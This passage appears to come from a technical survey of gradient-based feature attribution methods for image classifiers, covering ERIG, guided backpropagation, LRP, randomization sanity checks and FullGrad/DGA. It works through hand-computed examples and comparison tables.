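Linearity would have ruled this out. The running example is the sum of a saturating function and a ripple. IDGI gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the saturating function alone and zeros for the ripple alone, because the ripple's output never changes along the path. A linear method would therefore give (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the sum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity but consider this unimportant because, in practice, people explain complex networks rather than combinations of simpler models. Yet a network can easily contain a ripple with steep slopes and small height alongside the part that produces most of the change in its output.

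Entropy-Regularized IG, or ERIG, replaces the proportional split with an adjustable one. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, a paper from November 2026, look for the most even weights that still give steep features a chosen minimum of emphasis. The solution is a softmax of the squared slopes with a temperature τ:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / [exp(g_1²/τ) + ... + exp(g_n²/τ)]

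ERIG_i = sum over k of w_i(x^(k)) · [f(x^(k+1)) − f(x^(k))]

A low temperature gives nearly all the credit to the feature with the steepest gradient, while a high temperature spreads it evenly across features. Myana and colleagues use a temperature of τ = 3 in their main experiments.

| Running example | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.926 |
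| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.9993 |
| ERIG, very large τ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

No temperature brings x3 below a third, because the steepest feature always gets at least an equal share. Without the ripple, the model doesn't depend on x3 at all, but x3 still gets 26% of the credit at τ = 3 because exp(0) is 1. ERIG therefore violates the dummy axiom as well. All four rows of the table still satisfy completeness.

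### What the experiments measured

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on eleven networks. Six classify ImageNet photographs (ResNet101, EfficientNet, MobileNetV4, ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3), and five distinguish breeds of cats and dogs in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. All path methods used a black baseline and 200 steps. On tests that remove or restore pixels in order of attribution, ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44% on ImageNet, and on the pets it trailed by 0.40%. Over both datasets, its maps matched the outlines of objects about 24% better than the next-best method and were about 47 times as stable. The table shows some of the results for ResNet101:

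| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Overlap with object (high is good) | Instability (low is good) | Relative instability (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.1 |
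| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 102.3 |

Much of ERIG's gain in stability may come from spreading credit evenly. Suppose a colour picture has 224 by 224 pixels and no slope exceeds 0.1. At τ = 3, all the weights are then within about 0.3% of one another, and a map whose scores add up to 1 has a Euclidean length of only about 0.003. Even if such a map vanished, the change would be smaller than the 0.010 recorded for IDGI. On the relative measure, which divides by the size of the map, ERIG's advantage on ImageNet shrinks from 31–200 times to 1.4–13 times. On one of the pet classifiers, ERIG had the worst relative stability of all six methods.

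Myana and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the map can change when the input changes slightly. One part of the bound reflects the model's response and doesn't depend on the temperature τ. The other reflects changes in the weights and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. At a very high temperature, the weights are all equal and stop changing, which makes the map stable but useless for comparing pixels. The paper's noise measure also keeps improving as the temperature rises, even though performance on the removal tests and overlap with the object peak at an intermediate temperature. The researchers warn that less noise and more stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

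The overlap scores also need careful interpretation. IDGI and ERIG do almost equally well on insertion and deletion, which depend only on how the pixels are ranked, yet ERIG's overlap with the object is nearly eight times as high. The overlap test rescales each map and applies fixed cut-offs, which lowers IDGI's score because IDGI concentrates its attribution in a few extreme pixels. The softmax may therefore have improved how the scores are displayed more than how they rank the pixels.

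SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six ImageNet networks, even though it had the second-highest overlap with the object on five of them. But it did better on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Myana and colleagues compared each part's attribution score with the drop in the logit when that part was removed, and SmoothGrad came first on two of three networks.

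Myana and colleagues also tried giving each ERIG weight the sign of its slope. Overlap with the object rose on all six ImageNet networks, from 0.162 to 0.251 on ResNet101, but that network's insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and its deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.700. They explain that pixels on the object tend to push the output in a consistent direction, while background pixels push it both ways, so they cancel in the signed map even though the network responds to them. They call the unsigned version a "sensitivity map". This fits the running example, where ERIG picks out the steepest feature and expresses its steepness in units of contribution.

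## Changing the backward pass, and testing whether the map depends on the model

Path methods use the network's true gradients but change where to evaluate them and how to add them up. Other methods change the gradients by altering the rules of backpropagation, without changing the network's outputs. Some of these methods produce very sharp maps, but several of the sharpest maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones.

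### Three rules for a ReLU

In the backward pass, a signal R reaches each ReLU from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation lets R through if the unit's input z was positive. Deconvnet, an early visualization method, ignores z and lets R through only if R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

gradient: pass R if z > 0

Deconvnet: pass R if R > 0

guided backpropagation: pass R if z > 0 and R > 0

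A network with two features and three hidden units is enough to compare them:

y = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) − ReLU(3·x2)

At the input (1, 1), the three units receive 2, −1 and 3, so the output is 6 + 0 − 3 = 3. In the backward pass, the units receive the output weights 3, 2 and −1 as signals.

| Rule | Signals passed by the three units | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 0, −1 | 3 | 0 |
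| Deconvnet | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |

Near this input the output is 3·x1, because the effects of x2 through the first and third units cancel. The gradient correctly gives x2 a score of zero. Guided backpropagation keeps the effect through the first unit and drops the one that cancels it, so x2 scores as high as x1. Setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 3 to 5.

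Guided backpropagation also violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, because its scores depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes. The saturating term in the running example can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where the backward signal reaching the ReLU is always −1. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet discard negative backward signals, so x1 and x2 score zero at every input, including those where the true slope is 1. For positive inputs, the same term can also be written as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Guided backpropagation then gives x1 and x2 a score of 1 each at (2, 1, 0), where the term is flat.

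### Thresholds and soft gates

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argue that the maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs. A ReLU passes on any positive input, whether or not it matters to the decision. The gradient then flows back through these units, and multiplication at each layer can amplify small irrelevant signals.

To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced a 10-by-10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps still had nonzero scores in the corner. In another experiment, on 100 images, blocking internal activations on the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than blocking those on the background. Yet both kinds of activation seemed to survive the forward pass about equally often, though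 they judged this by eye and left the measurement to later work.

They call the gradient "untruthful" because it highlights a useless corner. But a nonzero gradient there is correct if the output changes slightly when those pixels change. The experiment shows that the network didn't learn to ignore the corner completely. This supports their explanation of where the noise comes from, but it doesn't show that the gradient is wrong.

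Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, multiplies each unit's activation a by the signal R that reaches it, and blocks the signal unless the product exceeds a threshold τ:

pass R if a·R > τ

The user sets the threshold at a percentile of these products in each layer. At τ = 0, the method is equivalent to guided backpropagation times input, with negative final scores set to zero. On ImageNet photographs, the maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations, and therefore most products, are zero. Above the 95th percentile, the map of a cabbage butterfly shrank to the spots on its wings. The user therefore decides how much of the picture appears relevant. A large product can also belong to a unit whose effect another unit cancels, as with the first unit in the three-unit example.

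Instead of blocking more signals, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, let some through units that are off. Suppose small changes to the input make z fluctuate with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. The unit is then on for a share Φ(z/σ) of the time, so they replace the on-off gate with this share:

pass Φ(z/σ)·R

With σ = 1, the gates in the three-unit example are 0.977, 0.159 and 0.999, and the scores are 3.25 for x1 and −0.70 for x2. The negative score comes largely from the second unit, which is off at (1, 1) but would switch on if x2 fell below 0.5.

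In a network with one hidden layer, this gives the same result as SmoothGrad without the sampling. In the running example, noise of σ = 1 on each feature gives x1 + x2 a standard deviation of √2. A soft gate of that width passes Φ(−2/√2) = 0.079 of the signal, which is exactly SmoothGrad's score for x1 and x2. In deeper networks, the two methods agree only if the units fluctuate independently. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider independence implausible for attention layers, so they soften only hard gates such as ReLU and max-pooling.

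They also replace the gradient with what they call a pullback. A network can be written as f(x) = W(x)·x, ignoring constants, where the weights W(x) depend on the input. The pullback sends the signal back through W(x), treating W(x) as fixed. It equals the gradient in ReLU networks but differs for smoother units such as SiLU, z·s(z), where s is the sigmoid. For SiLU, the gradient multiplies the signal by s(z) + z·s(z)·(1 − s(z)), and the pullback multiplies it by s(z) alone. At z = −1, these factors are 0.07 and 0.27, respectively.

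Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four methods and tested them on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images. Performance improved in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localization. Their best method, PullbackAscent, moves the image along the pullback in short steps, typically five, and uses the total change as the map. It reduced infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5 compared with the same procedure using gradients. When they chose "ostrich" as the target, the method added necks, eyes and beaks to pictures that contained no ostrich. The map therefore shows what would raise a class score, which is closer to a sensitivity than to a contribution.

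### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sends back shares of the output instead of slopes. Each unit i holds some relevance R_i and divides it among the units j below in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

R_j = sum over i of [a_j·w_ij / (sum over k of a_k·w_ik)] · R_i

Here a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ij is the weight from j to i. In the three-unit example, the output's relevance of 3 divides into 6, 0 and −3 across the units. The first unit passes 3 to each feature and the third passes −3 to x2, so x1 scores 3 and x2 scores 0. Gradient times input gives the same scores. Ancona and colleagues showed that the two methods agree in any ReLU network without added constants.

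The basic rule breaks down when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator:

R_j = sum over i of [a_j·w_ij / (z_i + ε·sign(z_i))] · R_i, where z_i = sum over k of a_k·w_ik

Some relevance now disappears at each layer. With ε = 1 in the three-unit example, the scores are 1.5 and −0.19, which no longer add up to 3.

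Other variants favour positive contributions. The gamma rule multiplies them by 1 + γ, so negative contributions become negligible as γ grows. In the limit, x1 and x2 each score 1.5 in the example, the same tie that guided backpropagation produced. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that LRP has consistently scored well on faithfulness, including in versions for transformers.

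### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced tests of whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. They began by observing that some attribution maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The first test randomizes the weights. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the top layer's weights with random values, then the next layer's too, and so on down to the input. After each step, they computed a new map and compared it with the original. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights as an alternative to drawing new ones.

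For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. In their example of CT scans, if an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

They applied the weight test to Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and used the small networks for the label test. They compared maps in four ways:

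- rank correlation (Spearman) of the signed scores
- rank correlation of the absolute scores
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern
- correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

| Method | When the weights are randomized | When the labels are randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
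| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still highlights the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially under the label test. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute scores stayed high, and a bird was still recognizable in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized.

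### Why some maps survive

Guided backpropagation comes close to reconstructing the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation and Deconvnet partly recover the input, even in a network with random weights. A single hidden layer shows how this can happen. Let

y = sum over i of v_i·ReLU(w_i·x)

where all the weights come from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The gradient and guided backpropagation both add up terms v_i·w_i, but over different units:

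gradient: all units with w_i·x > 0

guided backpropagation: units with w_i·x > 0 and v_i > 0

The condition w_i·x > 0 selects weight vectors that point towards the image rather than away from it. If the weights in w_i have standard deviation s, the average of the selected vectors is

average of w_i = s·√(2/π)·x/‖x‖

which is a rescaled copy of the image. In the gradient, positive and negative values of v_i multiply these vectors, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive v_i, so the copies add up. The result is a clear picture of x from a network that has learned nothing. Deconvnet doesn't check whether w_i·x is positive, but max-pooling can make a similar selection because it picks the positions where a filter responds most strongly.

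Kim and colleagues argue that Rectified Gradient avoids this problem because its thresholds vary by layer and depend on products that aren't normally distributed. They also found that its maps changed when an adversarial attack changed the predicted class. The argument about thresholds shows only that the proof doesn't apply. The adversarial result is better evidence, although it comes from visual comparison.

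LRP rules that keep only positive contributions have a different weakness, which Sixt and colleagues analysed in 2020. Each layer divides relevance into non-negative shares, and this repeated averaging erases information about where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%.

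| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the map is nearly the same wherever the relevance started, so it can't reflect much of what the later layers do, including which class they favour. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit sends 150% to the unit directly below it and −50% to the other, the difference between the relevance distributions from the two starting points doubles at every layer.

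*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives another explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomization. For the variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately, it proves bounds on the scores that don't depend on the size of the weights. The corresponding bound for gradients is a product of weight norms. This explains why the overall size of an LRP map may remain stable when the weights change, but rank correlation ignores size. The averaging argument explains more directly why the pattern remains.

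### What the test can miss

A map may stay similar after randomization because it is correct. In the investor example, contributions are weights times amounts, with $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2. If we replace both weights with independent draws from a zero-mean normal distribution, x1's contribution is still larger in magnitude about 99.4% of the time. An exact list of contributions would therefore almost always keep its order and appear to fail the test. Similarly, if a handwritten digit has a black background and the baseline is black, the background pixels contribute nothing in either the trained or the random network, so both maps show the digit.

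Conversely, passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful. A method that returns new random scores every time would pass perfectly. A grainy gradient map also has an advantage, because small changes in the weights may be enough to rearrange its speckles.

The result also depends on the task. In most photographs the object is the most prominent thing in the picture, so a map based on edges and a correct explanation may highlight the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), separated the two by training one network to identify a shape and another to identify a digit in the same multi-object images. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and this version of the test gives no reason to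 prefer the plain gradient. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because a network trained only on shapes can learn to filter out digits in its early layers, and guided backpropagation may reflect that even if its maps don't depend on the later layers.

The order of randomization also matters. Cascading randomization starts at the top, so at first the lower layers still compute the same trained features. A method that accurately shows which parts of the image those features respond to will produce a similar map. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the influence of speckle. The other randomizes the whole network and checks whether the map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, increases, instead of measuring similarity.

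### Two results from 2026

A method published in January 2026 shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks whose weights are all non-negative, using the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Their method SplitLRP applies the epsilon rule to this pair of networks. They replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier, with random values and compared the maps before and after. The table gives some of their results, in which a value near 1 means little change:

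| Method | Rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Deconvnet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, from layer 7 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.471 |

When the last three layers are randomized, SplitLRP's map barely changes by rank correlation, while the integrated gradients map changes almost completely. SplitLRP's map changes more than the integrated gradients map by SSIM. Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to the non-negative weights, which make the backward signals so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. The averaging described above should also occur because the shares are all non-negative.

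Even so, SplitLRP did well on a test that removes the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measures the drop in the class score. It scored 0.296, compared with 0.262 for integrated gradients and 0.203 for random scores. A map can therefore identify pixels that matter without depending much on the final layers. This is possible if those pixels show the main object, because removing it would lower the score of almost any class the network might assign to the picture. Such a map would be less useful for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

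*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease classifiers, ran the cascading test on SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a late layer by their average gradients, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The study used a small network, MobileNetV2, and 40 photographs of apple leaves. The table shows the rank correlation with the original map:

| Randomized layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
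|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Classifier and last five feature blocks | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that much of its map reflects low-level image structure. The first two rows are compatible with that, but the third is not, because an edge detector's output would stay the same in every row. The correlation drops to 0.321 once five trained feature blocks are random, so much of the map must depend on what those blocks learned. The classifier is a single layer that combines 1,280 features. A random combination of the same features would still respond to the same parts of the leaf, and the study ignored the signs of the gradients. SmoothGrad therefore seems to show where the network's features respond, but little about how the classifier uses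 them. These results come from one network and four closely related classes, so they may not hold elsewhere.

### Explanations and null hypotheses

None of these tests sets a threshold for how similar two maps may be before a method fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

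The proposed test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the features.
2. Compute T for the trained network.
3. Build B null networks, for example by randomizing all the weights or one block of layers, and explain each with the same method.
4. Compute the p-value:

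p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of the 20 matched or exceeded the trained network's T, p would be 4/21, or about 0.19.

The paper's own experiments concern probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model, far better than guessing. But they weren't significantly more accurate at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialized copies. Words carry information about sentiment, and some of it survives a pass through random layers, so someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have wrongly attributed all of that information to BERT's training.

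The paper calls this correction "a low bar", because an explanation can beat random networks while other explanations fit equally well. In its example, a model copies its input to two internal units and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each unit alone is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a researcher who tests only for sufficiency can name either unit, or both, as the explanation. Setting each unit separately shows that both are connected to the output. Similarly, in the running example, x1 and x2 can each saturate the model alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

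Choosing a null takes more care for attributions than for probes. In the investor example, gradient times input predicts exactly what happens when either investment is removed, whatever the weights are. T is therefore as high for every random model as for the real one, and the p-value is 1, even though the explanation is perfect. The test checks whether the method fits the trained network unusually well, so a method that is faithful to every network can't pass. A more suitable null would use the maps from random networks to predict the effects of changing features in the trained network. If those maps predicted the effects as well as the real map did, the real map would contain no evidence of what the network had learned.

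## Distilling the input and adding up local attributions

A path method explains an output partly by the network's gradients at dimmed versions of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider this a defect. Their method, FullGrad, uses only gradients at the input itself and attributes the rest of the output to constants inside the network. Distilled Gradient Aggregation (DGA) adapts FullGrad and applies it to a series of partly erased copies of the input.

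### Giving credit to the constants

In a ReLU network whose units add no constants, doubling the input doubles every weighted sum and therefore the output. Gradient times input then adds up exactly to the output:

f(x) = sum over features of x_i · (∂f/∂x_i)

Real networks do add constants, called biases, and gradient times input misses their share. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias b_k as one more input, so the same rule gives

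f(x) = sum over features of x_i · (∂f/∂x_i) + sum over biases of b_k · (∂f/∂b_k)

Srinivas and Fleuret call the terms of the second sum bias-gradients. Together, the two sums add up to the whole output without a baseline. They also found that a network's implicit constants, such as the running averages in batch normalization, are often much larger than its explicit biases. For smooth nonlinearities, Srinivas and Fleuret count whatever the gradient leaves unexplained as a further bias, so completeness holds by definition.

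The saturating term of the running example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has two biases of 1. At (2, 1, 0) the ReLU is off, so the bias inside it scores 0 and the one outside scores 1. Srinivas and Fleuret get the same result for the one-feature version of this network, and they prefer it to an attribution that depends on the choice of baseline. The scores add up to the output, but x1 and x2 still score 0, so the attribution credits the output to a constant and doesn't show which features produced it.

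*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that the scores in transformers do not add up to the output if one counts only the ordinary biases. Multiplying two complete functions gives scores that add up to twice the output. For example, for f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), gradient times input gives 1 + 1 = 2, although the output is 1. Layer normalization divides its inputs by their spread, so rescaling them barely changes the result, and the scores add up to almost zero.

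Mehri and colleagues restore the balance by treating attention weights and normalizing divisors as constants in the backward pass. They tested this on a vision transformer with FullGrad+, a variant of FullGrad that also adds gradient times input at every layer. On a test that hides the most influential parts of ImageNet pictures first, the change raised FullGrad+'s score from 44.2 to 63.1. Random maps scored 26.5. Gradient times input improved much less, from 34.4 to 38.6, and got worse on X-ray images.

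### The argument from weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret want all inputs in the same linear region to get the same map, a property they call weak dependence. The plain gradient has this property, but scores that add up to the output can't have it, because the output varies within a region.

Their theorem covers a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that someone could calculate the output from the map and the input together. A linear function of D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), but a map has only D numbers. Some functions must therefore share a map even though their outputs differ. This follows only if the map varies continuously with the weights, since a discontinuous code can pack D + 1 numbers into D. FullGrad avoids the problem by producing more scores than there are features.

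To show what goes wrong with path methods, they use this function:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 if both features are at most 1

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x2 if both are above 1

f(x1, x2) = 0 otherwise

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, yet integrated gradients ranks x2 higher at the first input and gives them equal attributions at the second. This is what one should expect of a contribution, although Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6, and the first 4 of that accumulated while the output was more sensitive to x2. The investor example had the same kind of reversal. The function is also strange because it jumps to 0 when only one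 feature exceeds 1, which no ReLU network can do. At (1.5, 1.5), deleting either feature therefore removes the whole output.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, reply that a path method can satisfy weak dependence if its baseline lies in the same linear region as the input. In the example, x1 then gets three times the score of x2 everywhere above 1. But the slopes are constant within a region, so integrating along such a path adds no information beyond the gradient at the input. In the running example, x1 and x2 would score zero again. Their method instead draws its baselines from training images with similar outputs. These images may lie in a different region from the input, so the slopes can differ, but weak dependence is then no longer guaranteed.

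### Turning full gradients into a heat map

A network can have far more biases than anyone could read as a list. In a convolutional layer, however, each filter applies the same bias at every position in the picture, so its bias-gradients form a small image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each such image, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the image to the size of the input, and adds up the results:

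FullGrad(x) = ψ(gradient times input) + sum over layers and filters of ψ(bias-gradients of that filter)

ψ stands for the three processing steps, which break the completeness that motivated the method. The absolute value removes the signs, and the rescaling gives a filter with a tiny effect as much weight as one with a large effect. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate and concede that, like any map, it can't satisfy both of their properties. They chose this version because it gave the sharpest pictures.

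On ImageNet, they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels and found that FullGrad's choices changed the output of a VGG-16 classifier least. They had first tried removing the highest-scoring pixels, but several methods then did about as well as random removal. The handwritten digits gave a less consistent picture:

| Method | Turning an 8 into a 3 (high is good) | Change after removing low-scoring pixels (low is good) |
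|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.004 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.08 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.34 |

The first test removes pixels that favour an 8 over a 3, so the sign of each attribution matters, and dropping the absolute values improves the result. In the second test, dropping the absolute values makes the result four times worse. The standard deviations in the first test are around 20, which is large compared with the differences between methods. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing ψ to suit the evaluation metric that matters for the application, which makes it hard to use that metric as independent evidence of faithfulness.

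Results also conflict on tests that remove the top-ranked pixels from a dataset and train a new network on what is left. In Srinivas and Fleuret's test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing the pixels FullGrad ranked highest lowered the new network's accuracy most, which is what a good map should do. But Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, found nearly the reverse on CIFAR-10. When the top 10% of pixels were removed, accuracy was 67.5% with FullGrad and 39.7% with integrated gradients. FullGrad matched integrated gradients only when 90% of the pixels were removed.

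### Distilling the picture

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2022), in *Distilled Gradient Aggregation* (DGA), accept the objection to integrated gradients but raise another against FullGrad. Because FullGrad uses a single point, its map can change when faint noise pushes the input into a neighbouring linear region. In their example picture, FullGrad's map changed visibly as they added noise, while the maps from integrated gradients and DGA stayed consistent. DGA therefore computes local scores at several points and averages them. "Distillation" here means purifying the picture by dimming or erasing features, not the more common practice of training a small network to imitate a large one.

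The local scores come from a simplified version called uniform FullGrad. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that FullGrad's processing overstates the biases of deep layers, so they add up all the bias-gradients and spread the total evenly over the features:

UFG_i(x) = x_i · (∂f/∂x_i) + (1/number of features) · [sum over biases of b_k · (∂f/∂b_k)]

This restores completeness and adds the same amount to every feature's score, so ranking the features by signed score gives the same order as gradient times input. The added amount matters only for which scores are positive and which are close to zero.

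DGA takes the original input as x̃(0), and the user sets a number of steps N and a threshold q. It then repeats four operations for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Compute the uniform FullGrad scores of the current input x̃(n).
2. Build a weak-contributor mask, which is 0 for the share n/N of features with the smallest absolute scores and 1 for the rest.
3. Build an extreme-positive-contributor mask, which is 0 for the features whose signed scores rank above the share q and 1 for the rest.
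4. Combine the masks and apply them to the original input:

x̃(n+1) = [(n/N) · weak mask + (1 − n/N) · extreme mask] · x

The weak-contributor mask removes a little more of the background at each step. Used alone, it can repeatedly keep the same misleading pixels, since a pixel may score highly because its value is large or its slope happens to be steep, and then keep that high score in every round. When Jeon and colleagues used only this mask on a picture of a French horn, it removed the player's body but left the face until the end. The extreme-positive-contributor mask prevents this by temporarily removing the top-scoring pixels to measure how the network responds to the rest of the picture. It has most of the weight in the early steps, and the weak-contributor mask has most of it later. Both masks apply to the original input, so an erased feature can come back.

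Finally, DGA sets negative local scores to zero and averages:

DGA_i(x) = (1/N) · [sum of max(0, UFG_i(x̃(n))) for n = 1, ..., N]

### Two examples by hand

A linear model makes the steps easy to follow:

f = 3·x1 + x2 + 0.2·x3 − 0.6·x4

At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 3.6. The model has no biases, so uniform FullGrad equals gradient times input. With N = 4 and q = 0.75, the extreme-positive-contributor mask removes only the top feature.

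| n | Input x̃(n) | Local scores | Weak mask and its weight | Extreme mask and its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0.2, −0.6) | (1, 1, 1, 1), 0 | (0, 1, 1, 1), 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0.2, −0.6) | (0, 1, 1, 1), 1/4 | (1, 0, 1, 1), 3/4 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 1, 1) | (2.25, 0.25, 0.2, −0.6) | (1, 0, 0, 1), 1/2 | (0, 1, 1, 1), 1/2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.1, −0.6) | (1, 0, 0, 0), 3/4 | (0, 1, 1, 1), 1/4 |
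| 4 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (2.25, 0.25, 0.05, −0.15) | | |

The average of the positive parts over steps 1 to 4 is (1.5, 0.5, 0.1375, 0). The order is right, but the scores add up to 2.1375 instead of 3.6. The evidence against the class has disappeared, so a reader couldn't tell x4 from a feature that the model ignores. Gradient times input, which DGA computes in its first step, was already exactly right for this model. The distillation also isn't very thorough. Feature x4 stays at full strength until the last step because it is never the most positive feature and rarely one of the weakest.

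The paper's pseudocode instead includes the original input as well as the four distilled ones and adds up the scores without dividing by N, which gives (9, 3, 0.75, 0). Skipping the division affects only the scale, but including the original input changes the proportions and could change a ranking. The researchers' published code also includes the original input, but it leaves out the last distilled one and divides by N.

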